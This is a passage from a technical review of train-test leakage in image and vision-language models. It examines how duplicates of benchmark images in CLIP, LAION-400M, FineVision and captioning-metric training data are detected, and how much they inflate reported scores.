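CLIP was about five points more accurate on Birdsnap's leaked images than on its clean ones, but the gap on Country211 was only about one point. Chance may explain part of both gaps. About 260 of Birdsnap's 2,149 test images leaked, and an accuracy measured on 260 images has a standard error of about three points.

Country211 overlaps so heavily with CLIP's training data because both include pictures from YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million items from Flickr. Radford and colleagues found that many captions of the overlapping pictures did not mention the place, so CLIP often trained on them without being given the country, which is what Country211 requires a model to identify. Captions of bird photographs probably name the species more often, which would fit the larger gap on Birdsnap.

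The same reasoning may help explain the small effects in the JFT audits, since JFT-300M uses different labels from the benchmarks. In the CIFAR datasets, by contrast, the copies usually have the same label as the test image.

### Missed copies, black frames and small birds

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check by hand how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. Missed copies shrink the estimated effect of overlap because they stay in the supposedly clean subset. Suppose 10% of a test set has leaked, and a model labels 90% of the leaked images and 60% of the others correctly. Its reported accuracy is 63%, three points above its accuracy on the clean images. If the detector finds only half of the copies, the other half raise the measured clean accuracy to 61.6%, and the estimated effect falls to 1.4 points.

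Radford and colleagues worry that false matches would also lead to an underestimate. They detected no copies in nine benchmarks, which they take as evidence that false matches are rare. But they set each threshold after looking at the matches, so they could have chosen thresholds that excluded every false match in those benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, they noticed many false matches between small objects such as birds and planes, which look alike at 32 × 32 pixels.

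False matches distort the overall estimate less than missed copies do. If the wrongly flagged images are as hard as other clean images, removing them leaves the clean accuracy about the same. But including them in the leaked subset moves its accuracy closer to the clean accuracy, so the binomial test is less likely to detect an effect.

The estimate is unreliable when the flagged images are unusual. In Kinetics-700, a benchmark for recognising actions in videos, many of the flagged images were black frames from transitions between scenes. Black frames match one another but don't show the action, so accuracy on the leaked subset appeared to be 20% lower. This case was easy to spot, but Radford and colleagues suspect there are subtler ones, and point out that harder images in the leaked subset could hide a real benefit from memorisation.

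Radford and colleagues take some reassurance from the audits by Mahajan and colleagues and Kolesnikov and colleagues, who also found little effect on overall scores. The comparison of two JFT networks is more relevant support because it doesn't depend on leaked and clean images being equally hard. However, fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set may overwrite some of what a network memorised earlier, and CLIP's zero-shot tests involve no fine-tuning.

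### A 2024 objection

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, call CLIP's overlap analysis "not rigorous" because it assumes that leaked images are like the rest of the test set. They were studying CLIP's robustness, or how well its accuracy holds up on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A standard ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% accuracy on the original ImageNet test set to 62.7% on ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues collected. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP falls only from 59.9% to 52.6%. Wang and colleagues suspected that CLIP's smaller drop was partly due to copies of test images in its training data.

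Wang and colleagues searched YFCC100M for near-duplicates of test images because OpenAI has not released CLIP's full training data. They compared images using CLIP's own embeddings, removed all test images above a similarity threshold and scored CLIP again. Its accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, which consists of ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of various artworks. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness on natural photographs is at least partly due to overlap. They also found very similar or identical pictures by searching Google Images for examples from ImageNetV2, which shows that copies exist online but not that CLIP trained on them.

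Their objection is sound, but it also applies to their own experiment, which removes images from the test set and compares the scores. Radford and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem. They had also rejected the kind of CLIP embeddings that the experiment's detector uses, which make the problem worse. An ImageNetV2 picture with a close match in YFCC100M may be an ordinary photograph of a common subject, which CLIP would label correctly without having trained on a copy. Removing such pictures would lower the score even if CLIP had memorised nothing.

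A useful control, like the one in Sun and colleagues' audit, would be to test a network that had never trained on YFCC100M. If it lost as much accuracy as CLIP on the cleaned ImageNetV2, the cleaned set must be harder than the original. Retraining CLIP without the copies would be a better test, and researchers have since done this with pruned versions of LAION-400M.

### Finding copies by their effect on the model

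All of these audits look for training images that resemble a test image. *Datamodels* describes a way to search for training images that change the model's answer on it:

1. Train a large number of networks, each on a different random portion of the training set.
2. For one test image, record each network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The margin is positive if the answer is right.
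3. Fit a formula that predicts the margin from the list of training images the network had.
4. Take the training images with the largest weights as candidate copies.

The formula is a simple sum:

predicted margin = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + θ₂s₂ + … + θₙsₙ

Here sⱼ is 1 if training image j was in the portion and 0 if not, and θⱼ is its weight. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, so most become zero. Suppose θ₀ is −1 for a test picture of a frog, a near-duplicate in the training set has a weight of 1.5, and another training image of a frog has a weight of 0.4. If the network trains on both images, the predicted margin is 0.9 and it should classify the test picture correctly. Without the near-duplicate, the predicted margin is −0.6 and the network should misclassify it.

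The formula estimates how the network would have done without the copy, which comparing full and clean scores cannot show. The researchers tested such predictions by retraining without groups of training images. On CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.96.

To look for leakage in CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of the training set, which takes about a week on a machine with eight GPUs. They then showed nine crowd workers each test image with its ten highest-weighted training images. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half of the workers saw a training image from the same scene. Recht and colleagues found 8%, but with a narrower definition than "same scene".

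The researchers could test the method more strictly on Functional Map of the World, a set of satellite images with geographic coordinates. They counted a test image as leaked if a training image's location was within a chosen distance of its own, then checked whether that training image was among the ten with the largest weights. Ranking by weight found more of these pairs than a nearest-neighbour search with embeddings.

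The formula can miss copies of a test image when the training set contains several of them. If there are ten copies, a random half of the training set includes at least one 99.9% of the time, so almost every network trains on a copy and the formula cannot show how much the copies matter. A random tenth includes at least one only 65% of the time. In one CIFAR-10 example, training on random tenths revealed a group of near-duplicates that training on random halves had missed.

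In *Dataset Deduplication with Datamodels*, Liao (2022) adapted the method to training without class labels and used it to look for ImageNet validation images in YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned pictures from YFCC100M. Liao concludes that datamodels can work for filtering large unlabelled collections, but also discusses difficulties with the method. An obvious difficulty is the amount of computation, because the method needs many thousands of training runs and training CLIP even once on 400 million pictures takes a lot.

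### What later developers did, and how to report both scores

Developers have since used both strategies. The organisers of *DataComp* removed suspected copies from their pool before training, which suited a benchmark with a fixed list of tests. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*, which also presents networks trained on Instagram pictures, relies on the 2018 audit for its claim that overlap is small.

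*Reversible Column Networks* (2022), which describes a large image classifier, compared the labels that a model predicted for training and validation images. This comparison flagged more than 10,000 suspicious images, of which about 1,200 were exact duplicates or near-duplicates. Leaving these copies in the training set raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1%, which the paper attributes to the copies' lack of true labels. If each of the 1,200 copies matches a different validation image, the copies cover 2.4% of the validation set and raised accuracy on those images by at most about four points.

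When retraining is too expensive, developers can report the full and clean scores side by side. The full score allows comparison with older results, and a large gap is a sign that leakage may matter. Readers also need to know the size of the leaked subset, the detector and the threshold, since a small gap means little if the detector misses most copies. Testing a control model on the same two sets of images would show how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

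Clean scores are harder to compare between models than full scores, because each training set overlaps with different test images. In Kolesnikov and colleagues' audit, the clean part of ImageNet's validation set had 43,530 images for the network trained on JFT-300M and 49,121 for the one trained on ImageNet alone. A network could get a higher clean score just because its clean images were easier. For a fair comparison, researchers should score all the models on the images that are clean for every model.

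## LAION-400M: searching and pruning a web-scale training set

LAION-400M is an open list of links to about 400 million captioned web images, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Researchers can search this training data for test images, delete what they find, retrain the model and compare the scores. The comparison can separate the effect of leakage from differences that accompany it, such as leaked images being easier. Researchers can't do this for the original CLIP because OpenAI has kept its training data secret.

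### Searching without comparing every pair

An exact search compares each test image with every training image, which is about 20 trillion pairs for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and LAION's 407 million images. LAION's published CLIP embeddings have 512 numbers each, so computing the cosine similarities takes about 10 quadrillion multiplications, or 12 days on a processor core that does 10 billion a second. Graphics processors are thousands of times faster, but the embeddings take up about 417 gigabytes at two bytes per number, which usually exceeds the memory of a single graphics processor.

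Researchers therefore use approximate indexes, which skip most of the comparisons and sometimes miss the nearest image. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, describe a widely used toolkit for building them. It reduces the number of comparisons by clustering. Before any search, the program sorts the N training embeddings into K clusters and stores the centre of each. To search, it compares the test image with all K centres, picks the P nearest clusters and looks only inside those. If the clusters are equally large, the number of comparisons is

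K + P × N / K

The number of comparisons is smallest when K = √(P × N). For 400 million images and P = 16, the best K is 80,000, and a search takes 80,000 + 16 × 5,000 = 160,000 comparisons, 2,500 times fewer than an exact search. The search can miss a cropped copy that lies just across a cluster boundary, in a cluster the program does not open. Opening more clusters finds more copies but takes longer.

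Product quantisation saves memory by cutting each embedding into short pieces and replacing each piece with the closest entry in a small table of typical pieces. With 64 pieces and 256 entries per table, an embedding takes up 64 bytes instead of 1,024, and all of LAION-400M fits into about 26 gigabytes. But similarities computed from compressed embeddings are approximate, so a copy with a true similarity of 0.96 may come out at 0.93 and fall below a threshold of 0.95. One solution is to use the compressed embeddings only to draw up a shortlist, then compare the original embeddings.

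Ramos and colleagues first tried a single index for all of LAION-400M and found that it retrieved poorly because of the collection's size. They then split the collection into about 400 parts of one million images, built an index for each, and searched every one. They do not explain why this worked better, but the formula suggests a reason. With a million images and P = 16, the best K is 4,000, so each search covers 0.4% of the clusters instead of 0.02%. Compression also makes the similarities less accurate, and a true copy now has to outrank only a million other images instead of 400 million. This takes about 8,000 comparisons in each index, or 3.2 million per test image. That is 20 times as many as with the single index but 125 times fewer than in an exact search.

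They also had to correct a mismatch. The embeddings that LAION supplies did not quite match the output of OpenAI's own CLIP code until Ramos and colleagues resized the test images in the way LAION had. Without that step, even identical images might have missed the 0.98 threshold. (For its later collection of two billion images, LAION released both embeddings and a ready-made index, as *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) notes.)

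### Three searches, three leakage rates

Ramos and colleagues found that LAION-400M contains copies of 10.67% of the test images in OpenImages, 9.60% in TextCaps, 4.64% in ImageNet, 4.59% in COCO and 1.81% in Flickr30k. The first two figures are related because TextCaps consists of OpenImages pictures with new captions. All five figures include both identical images (a similarity of at least 0.98) and near-identical ones (0.95 to 0.98), which are the larger group.

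Two other teams searched the same collection and found different rates of duplication. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), who presented OpenCLIP models in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, looked for test images with exactly the same perceptual hash as a LAION image. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) used CLIP embeddings from a different version of the network than Ramos and colleagues had used. They counted a test image as duplicated if its distance to a LAION image was below 0.05.

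| Test set | Ramos and colleagues | Cherti and colleagues | Mayilvahanan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 4.56% | 1.02% | 0.14% |
| ImageNetV2 | – | 1.35% | 0.24% |
| ImageNet-R (art, toys and other renditions) | – | 3.80% | 0.99% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | – | 5.15% | 3.05% |
| ObjectNet | – | 0.10% | 0% |
| COCO | 4.59% | 1.12% | – |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% | 1.30% | – |

The hash misses most cropped and watermarked copies, which lowers the duplicate rates it produces. It also falsely matches pictures with plain backgrounds. Cherti and colleagues show examples from ImageNet-Sketch, where most images are black lines on white paper. These false matches probably explain why the hash found more apparent copies of sketches than the embeddings did.

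The gap between 4.56% and 0.14% for ImageNet is more puzzling, because a distance of 0.05 would normally correspond to a cosine similarity of 0.95. If Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured straight-line distance instead, their threshold was much stricter, at a similarity of about 0.999. Different networks also place the same two pictures at different distances. But the two teams' counts were fairly close when they searched ImageNet's own training set for the validation images (1,680 for Ramos and colleagues and 1,336 for Mayilvahanan and colleagues), and far apart when they searched LAION (2,281 and 70).

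LAION is about 300 times the size of ImageNet's training set, so far more lookalikes could pass a slightly loose threshold. Many of the 2,281 are probably lookalikes, which would fit Ramos and colleagues' remark that their near-identical pairs often show one object in different poses. The count of 70 may be too low, since 271 validation images passed even the 0.98 threshold. All three searches would be roughly compatible with a few hundred real copies, or less than 1% of the validation set.

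The choice of network and a visual check of the matches can greatly change the measured duplicate rate. In *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026) searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for the images in SLAKE, a set of questions about scans. One network flagged 19.8% of the images and a larger one flagged 4.2%, although the researchers had set both thresholds by the same rule. When they inspected all 20 flagged images, they found that at most one had a real duplicate and the others matched scans of different patients taken from the same angle.

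### OpenCLIP's scores on the leaked images

Ramos and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION by zero-shot classification of the ImageNet validation images:

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| With an identical copy in LAION | 271 | 60.15% |
| All except these 271 | 49,729 | 54.15% |
| Random sample | 271 | 53.51% |
| With an identical or near-identical copy | 2,281 | 67.65% |
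| All except these 2,281 | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| Random sample | 2,281 | 54.84% |

(They print 2,281 as the size of the larger clean subset as well, but only 47,719 fits the averages.)

Accuracy was 14 points higher on the leaked images than on the clean ones. Because only 4.56% of the images were leaked, the gap raised the overall score by 0.64 points. Ramos and colleagues say the gap "strongly suggests" that the model benefited from training on the leaked images, and they cite the random samples as a control.

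The random sample of 2,281 images rules out luck, but the leaked images may still be easier to classify. The detector selected images with a very close match among 400 million web pictures, and these are likely to show common things photographed in the usual way, such as a mug on a white background. A model could label the mug correctly because it has trained on thousands of other mugs. If the model would have scored 62% on the leaked images without the copies, inflation would be 0.26 points (4.56% of 5.65) instead of 0.64.

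The table suggests that image difficulty affects accuracy. The 2,281 images appear to include the 271 identical ones. If so, accuracy on the 2,010 that were only near-identical was about 68.7%, more than eight points higher than on the identical ones. Memorisation should help at least as much when the copy is unaltered, so neither it nor chance easily explains the difference. Many near-identical matches may instead be lookalikes of easy, common subjects.

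In a retrieval test, the identical copies made more difference. The model received a Flickr30k photograph and had to find its caption among 31,783. Ramos and colleagues ran the test ten times per subset, each time with 200 randomly drawn photographs:

| Flickr30k photographs | Correct caption ranked first | Correct caption in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33.22% | 64.13% |
| With an identical copy in LAION | 45.55% | 79.20% |
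| Without one | 36.00% | 66.15% |
| In the near-identical leaked subset | 34.90% | 68.25% |
| Outside it | 33.05% | 63.75% |

The 36.00% must be a few points too high by chance, since photographs without an identical copy make up more than 99% of the dataset and their true score has to be close to 33.22%. Photographs with an identical copy therefore score about 12 points higher. Ramos and colleagues also report that results on these photographs varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 1.19 points, against 3.14 for the clean ones), and suggest that the model was familiar with them. A simpler explanation is that each draw of 200 contained nearly the same pictures, since by the reported leakage rates at most about 230 Flickr30k photographs have an identical copy in LAION.

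The 12-point difference could come from memorised captions, especially if some copies came from web pages that also showed the Flickr30k captions, but Ramos and colleagues did not compare the captions. The difference affects only 0.7% of the photographs, so it adds less than 0.1 points to the overall score.

Cherti and colleagues also found little effect. They removed the flagged images from the two test sets with the most matches and retested a larger OpenCLIP model. Accuracy went from 89.32% to 89.21% on ImageNet-R and from 66.57% to 66.59% on ImageNet-Sketch. However, they had trained this model on LAION-2B, which has 2.3 billion pairs, but searched only LAION-400M for copies. Test images copied only in LAION-2B therefore stayed in the subset treated as clean.

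### Accuracy rises with similarity

Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained CLIP to explain why it does so well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R. These test sets use ImageNet's classes but show things such as drawings, paintings and toys, and networks trained on ImageNet's photographs do badly on them. LAION contains many drawings. For 98% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, the most similar picture in LAION-400M is closer than any in ImageNet's training set.

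They began by plotting accuracy against each test image's similarity to its nearest LAION image. Accuracy was 35% for sketches with a nearest-neighbour similarity of about 0.38, which have no close match in LAION, and it rose with similarity to up to 69% for sketches with a duplicate. The correlation held for other test sets too. This is a further reason to distrust a plain comparison of leaked and clean images, because accuracy starts rising at similarities far below that of any copy and is highest for the leaked images.

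The retraining used a version of LAION already thinned of duplicates and very similar images, which left 199.8 million images. Using this smaller set halved the computation and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Each model still took several days to train on eight GPUs.

They first removed 50, 100 or 150 million images in different orders. Accuracy on a test set fell much faster when they removed the images most similar to it than when they removed images at random. Removing the least similar images did little harm until fewer than 100 million images were left. Removing the most similar images sometimes raised accuracy on two unrelated digit benchmarks, so those images were not simply the best in the collection. But deleting the 50 million images closest to a test set also deletes a large share of all pictures of its subjects, so this experiment is weak evidence about the effect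 of copies.

### The similarity gap

Their main experiment removed far fewer images. It made LAION no more similar to each test image than ImageNet's training set is. For a training set D and a test image tᵢ, they take the similarity of the nearest training image,

sᵢ(D) = max cos(tᵢ, x), over all images x in D

and call the full list of these values, one for each of the n test images, the similarity gap:

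S(D) = {s₁(D), s₂(D), …, sₙ(D)}

Despite its name, the gap is a list of similarities and not a difference. The pruning rule is to delete a LAION image x if, for at least one test image tᵢ,

cos(tᵢ, x) > sᵢ(ImageNet training set)

Each test image thus has its own threshold. If the nearest ImageNet training picture to a sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.70, every LAION image with a similarity above 0.70 to that sketch must be removed. If the nearest training picture to a sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.82, a LAION image with a similarity of 0.80 to that sketch can stay.

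Mayilvahanan and colleagues then added ImageNet's training images to LAION, with captions such as "a photo of a violin", so that the two similarity gaps matched exactly. They trained one model on everything, one for each of six pruned versions, and one on a version pruned for all six test sets at once. The table gives the accuracies in per cent:

| Pruned for | Images removed | ImageNet validation | Sketch | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
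|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.66 | 50.21 | 23.33 | 72.90 | 59.70 | 43.99 |
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.62 | 49.58 | 23.47 | 72.74 | 59.47 | 45.08 |
| Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34 | 44.78 | 22.70 | 69.35 | 59.52 | 44.12 |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 68.85 | 50.25 | 22.99 | 72.44 | 60.05 | 44.43 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71 | 46.92 | 23.44 | 69.48 | 59.60 | 45.08 |
| ImageNetV2 | 274,325 | 68.79 | 50.45 | 23.19 | 72.58 | 59.84 | 45.33 |
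| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 68.75 | 50.14 | 22.70 | 72.82 | 59.37 | 43.73 |
| All six | 12,352,759 | 68.05 | 44.12 | 22.15 | 67.88 | 58.61 | 44.39 |

(ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ImageNet-trained networks find hard, and ObjectNet of objects in unusual positions.)

Removing a test set's near-duplicates from LAION clearly lowered the score on that test set in only two cases, ImageNet-Sketch (by 5.4 points) and ImageNet-R (by 3.4). The other changes are mostly noise. ObjectNet's score ranges from 43.7 to 45.3 across the models, even though the team found no near-duplicates of its images in LAION. The results were similar when the team left out ImageNet's training images, with drops of 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 4.4 on ImageNet-R.

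### What the retrained models rule out

Based on the trend among networks trained only on ImageNet, a model with 68% accuracy on the validation images should get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained on data pruned for that test set still got 44.8%, although the pruned data contained nothing closer to the test sketches than ImageNet does. This is strong evidence against the idea that most of CLIP's lead comes from copies and close lookalikes of the test images. Comparing results on leaked and clean subsets could not have provided this evidence.

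Leakage may still affect scores. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report only averages over whole test sets, and only 1,553 of the 50,889 sketches (3%) have near-duplicates. Even a large fall in accuracy on those sketches would barely change the average.

The 5.4-point drop overstates how much copies of test sketches had inflated the score. The pruning removed about 164 images for every test sketch, and almost all of them were other drawings, which a model may legitimately learn from. Even if accuracy on the 1,553 duplicated sketches had fallen from 69% to zero, the overall score would have dropped by only 2.1 points. A fall to 45%, about the average for the pruned model, would have lowered it by 0.7 points.

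The ImageNet validation column is even less informative about leakage. The pruning rule keeps any LAION copy of a validation image if ImageNet's training set has an equally close one, and 1,336 validation images have a near-duplicate in that training set. In the main experiment, all the models also trained directly on those ImageNet near-duplicates.

Another limitation is that the thinned-out LAION had already lost most repeated pictures, including repeated copies of test images, and repetition seems to matter for memorisation. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training data of text models and found that the effect on accuracy grew with the number of repetitions. The effect partly faded as training went on, but after 144 repetitions it was still measurable much later. A picture that occurs dozens of times in the full LAION-400M might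 therefore be memorised more strongly than the retrained models could show.

Largely the same group later challenged its own interpretation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). The pruned training sets still contained millions of drawings and paintings, so the models had trained on the style of the test images even if not on close matches. The group trained a classifier to separate photographs from such renditions and found that at least 6.4% of the set pruned for all six tests were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million LAION images that the classifier had identified as photographs. This model averaged 22.0% accuracy on seven rendition test sets, compared with 40.7% for a model trained on 57 million random LAION images. On photographs, the two models differed by less than one point.

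Both results can be true, because CLIP needs drawings in its training data to do well on drawings, but they do not have to be copies of the test drawings. Training on other drawings undermines the claim that CLIP does well on kinds of pictures it has never trained on, but it is not leakage as defined here.

### The same images, with and without their copies

To measure the effect of the copies, researchers would have to score the same test images using models trained with and without the copies. *Captured by Captions* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to define memorisation in CLIP for a single image and its caption. It compares how closely the two embeddings align in a model trained with the pair and in one trained on the same data without it. A benchmark study would compare accuracy instead, and training one model per image would take far too much compute.

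Two models could be enough. The researchers would confirm the copies by eye, divide the leaked test images at random into groups A and B, and train model 1 without the copies of A and model 2 without the copies of B. The effect of the copies is

effect = ½ [acc₂(A) − acc₁(A)] + ½ [acc₁(B) − acc₂(B)]

where acc₁(A) is model 1's accuracy on group A, and so on. Suppose the copies raise accuracy by four points, but model 1 happens to be two points worse than model 2 on everything. The difference is then six points on group A and two on group B, and the average is the correct four. If 3% of the test images leaked, inflation is 3% of four points, or 0.12 points.

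Such an experiment could detect only fairly large effects. With 1,500 leaked images and two models that disagree on a fifth of them, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so detecting a one-point effect would require several pairs of models. At several days per model, a university group could manage that.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Never Seen Before*. They built a retrieval benchmark, ZeroSight, from frames of videos published after March 2022, so that existing CLIP models could not have trained on them. In each task, a model receives a picture and a requested change, such as adding another person, and has to find a picture that fits both. They tested several CLIP models before and after training them further on the benchmark's own images with machine-written captions. Every model improved, the largest by up to 8.68%.

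The test images stayed the same, so differences in difficulty cannot explain the improvement. But the extra training may also have taught the models about video frames in general. To separate this effect from memorisation, Yang and colleagues would have needed to train a second group of models on equally many frames from other videos. They also trained their models on the test images just before the test, which makes memorisation more likely than a single appearance among 400 million pictures does.

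Instead of retraining a model without the copies, researchers can test one that was never trained on them, which takes less computation. Xu and colleagues did this in their medical audit. They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the correct answers to questions about flagged and unflagged scans. The differences were small and went in both directions, and BLIP-2, a general model with no known training on medical questions, showed a difference of similar size. This fits their finding that hardly any of the flagged scans were real copies.

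### Deleting the copies before training

Deleting copies from a web-scale training set removes little data. Even removing 12.4 million images, 6% of the collection, lowered accuracy on the ImageNet validation images by only 0.6 points, and far fewer images are real copies. False matches therefore do little harm to a general-purpose model, as in the cleaning of *DataComp*.

However, too wide a search removes useful training images when the test set covers a narrow subject. If a developer deletes everything that resembles ImageNet-Sketch, the model will be worse at sketches, and its lower score will understate what it could have learned without leakage. For a fair test, developers should remove copies of the test images but keep other pictures of the same things.

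LAION-400M is a list of links, so a team can easily share its deletions by publishing the entries to leave out, which others can then skip when they download the images. Links also stop working over time, which complicates audits. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could download only 377 million images, so a later download used for training may lack some of the copies counted in an audit of the full list. Developers who want others to be able to check for leakage need to record which images they used.

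## Vision-language training sets: leaked images with and without their questions

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question about it and writes an answer. Its benchmarks consist of pictures, questions and answers, and each of these can leak with or without the others. Suppose a test question asks for the speed limit on a road, and the photograph shows a sign with the number 35:

| The training data contain | What the model could memorise |
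|---|---|
| The photograph, the question and the answer | The answer |
| The photograph and a caption that mentions the 35 mph sign | The answer, in other words |
| The photograph and a question about the colour of a car | Nothing about the speed limit |
| The question and answer without the photograph | The answer, if the question's wording is distinctive |

Dataset makers reuse photographs, so the same image often appears with different questions. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) trace several such cases in *Both Text and Images Leaked!*. VQAv2, a collection of questions about photographs, and a benchmark of COCO captions both take their pictures from COCO, so a developer who trains on VQAv2 may train on the caption benchmark's pictures without its captions.

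### FineVision: flagged images in four training sets

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, released FineVision as a ready-made training set for vision-language models. Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) combined more than 200 public datasets into 24 million samples with 17 million images. Some of the sources were repackaged copies. For example, the team found three versions of AI2D, a set of science diagrams, and merged them.

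They looked for leakage with SSCD, the copy detector trained to keep unrelated images apart. They embedded the images in 66 test sets and all the training images, then flagged every training image with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 to any test image. They ran the same search on three rival training sets. They then trained a small model (460 million parameters) on each set, with and without the flagged images, and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks.

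| Training set | Images | Flagged | Flagged images (approx.) | Drop in score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | 61,000 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | 54,000 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | 124,000 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | 176,000 | 1.6 points |

The numbers of flagged images can be calculated from the other two columns. FineVision has the lowest rate but the most flagged images. The rate is a share of the training images, so adding unrelated images lowers it even if every leaked image stays. A test score depends on how many test questions are affected, which this rate does not measure.

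Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that leakage does not explain FineVision's advantage, and their results support this. The model trained on FineVision led the one trained on Cambrian-7M by 5.1 points before the removal and by about two points more after it.

The drops are harder to interpret. Differences in difficulty between leaked and clean images cannot explain them, because both versions of each model answered the same questions. But the removal also took out useful training images that were not copies. Wiedmann and colleagues show false matches that include charts with the same template and different numbers, which scored just above the threshold. Such charts are useful training data for a chart benchmark. Removing an equal number of similar images that match no test image would have shown how much this loss matters, but they report no such control. They also don't report how much scores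 vary between training runs.

The search also missed some copies of hand-drawn pictures, whose similarity scores fell just below the 0.95 threshold. Wiedmann and colleagues chose this threshold after looking at examples, to keep false matches rare. It is much stricter than 0.75, the threshold at which SSCD reaches 90% precision on the Image Similarity Challenge.

The abstract of *FineVision* mentions "decontamination against 66 public benchmarks", but the released dataset still contains the images flagged as matching benchmark test images. Wiedmann and colleagues left them in because a match is "not a definitive indicator of a contaminated sample". They published the search program and the embeddings of the test images so that developers can remove the matches themselves.

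### Whether a match on the image alone overstates leakage

*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a report on selecting better training data for such models, counts a training sample as leaked only if both its image and its text substantially match a test item. A sample with the same image but a different question stays in the training set as a valid example. Matching text alone is not enough either, because a question such as "What is the title of this chart?" accompanies thousands of unrelated charts.

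The developers compare texts by joining each question to its answer and looking for shared sequences of words that span both. On its own, "How many bars are shown?" matches every exercise in counting bars, but the end of that question followed by a particular answer is more specific to one test item.

This rule avoids discarding harmless images, but it can miss leaked answers. A model that memorises the training caption "a road with a 35 mph sign" can answer the question about the speed limit, although the caption and the question share hardly any words. The developers list exceptions to their rule, including "fact-dump contamination", which presumably covers texts that state many facts about a picture.

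Counting every image match tends to overstate leakage, while requiring matching text tends to understate it. With a perfect image detector, the true number of leaked answers would lie between the two counts. The gap between them could be large for a photograph of a busy street, because people can ask dozens of unrelated questions about it. It should be small for a picture of a single road sign, since almost any text about the picture would mention the number on the sign.

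A test image leaked without its answer could still help a model a little, because training on it may teach the model to recognise what it shows. Measuring this effect requires training a model on the test images paired with other texts. An audit of captioning metrics comes close to doing this.

### Captioning metrics trained on their test ratings

A captioning metric is a program that scores how well a caption describes a picture. Researchers use these metrics to compare captioning models, and they train some of the metrics on human ratings. In *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited three collections of these ratings: Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Each has a training set and a test set, and the later collections reuse material from earlier ones.

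Zhang and colleagues compared decoded pixels and exact caption text, and found 68.4% of Polaris's test samples in Spica's training set and 50.2% in Nebula's. Polaris's training set contains 43.3% of Spica's test samples and 24.4% of Nebula's. The human ratings leaked too, since the average rating is identical for 96.7% of the image-caption pairs that Polaris's test set shares with Spica's training set and for 99.9% of those it shares with Nebula's.

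Polaris stores every rating as a separate sample, and the copied pairs tend to have several ratings, so the overlap with Spica is only 32% when counted by pair. The higher figure is the relevant one for scores, because researchers calculate them over individual ratings. A looser search that allowed for re-saved images and small wording changes raised the four large shares by less than one percentage point.

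The usual score for a metric is Kendall's τ. It compares every two samples that people rated differently and checks whether the metric puts them in the same order:

τ = 2(C − D) / (n² (m − 1) / m)

C is the number of pairs in the same order, D is the number in the opposite order, n is the number of samples and m is the number of different human scores. If four captions have four different scores and the metric orders five of the six pairs correctly, τ is 2 × 4 / 12, or 0.67. Zhang and colleagues multiply τ by 100 and call each unit a point.

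They retrained two metrics, Pearl and DENEB, on their original training sets (Spica's and Nebula's) and on versions without the duplicates, three times each. On the Polaris test set, Pearl scored 61.3 with the duplicates and 57.6 without them. The table shows how much higher Pearl's score was with the duplicates in training:

| Polaris test samples | Number | All captions | Without captions rated lowest |
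|---|---|---|---|
| Image and caption in the training set | 17,856 | +6.4 | +6.9 |
| Image in the training set with other captions only | 5,987 | +0.1 | +2.6 |
| Image not in the training set | 2,279 | +1.2 | +2.2 |

Removing the duplicates made Pearl about one point worse even on images that had never leaked. Zhang and colleagues subtracted this general loss, which left a loss of 5.2 points on the duplicated samples. As a control, they removed the same number of similar samples instead of the duplicates, and Pearl kept its advantage on the duplicated samples. This advantage also grew with each pass over the training data, from 2.5 to 10.4 points, while scores on the other samples stayed level. These results are strong evidence of memorisation.

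The row for images with other captions is relevant to FineVision. Its gain of 0.1 is uninformative, because 84% of the samples have the lowest possible rating. Samples with equal ratings don't count against each other, and most of these captions are mismatches obvious enough for any metric to detect. Without the lowest-rated samples, the gain is 2.6 points, about the same as for images that were not in the training set. So there is no sign that the picture alone helped, but the remaining 958 samples are too few to rule out an effect of a few points. A vision-language model might also benefit more than a captioning metric, since a text about one part of a picture can answer a question about it.

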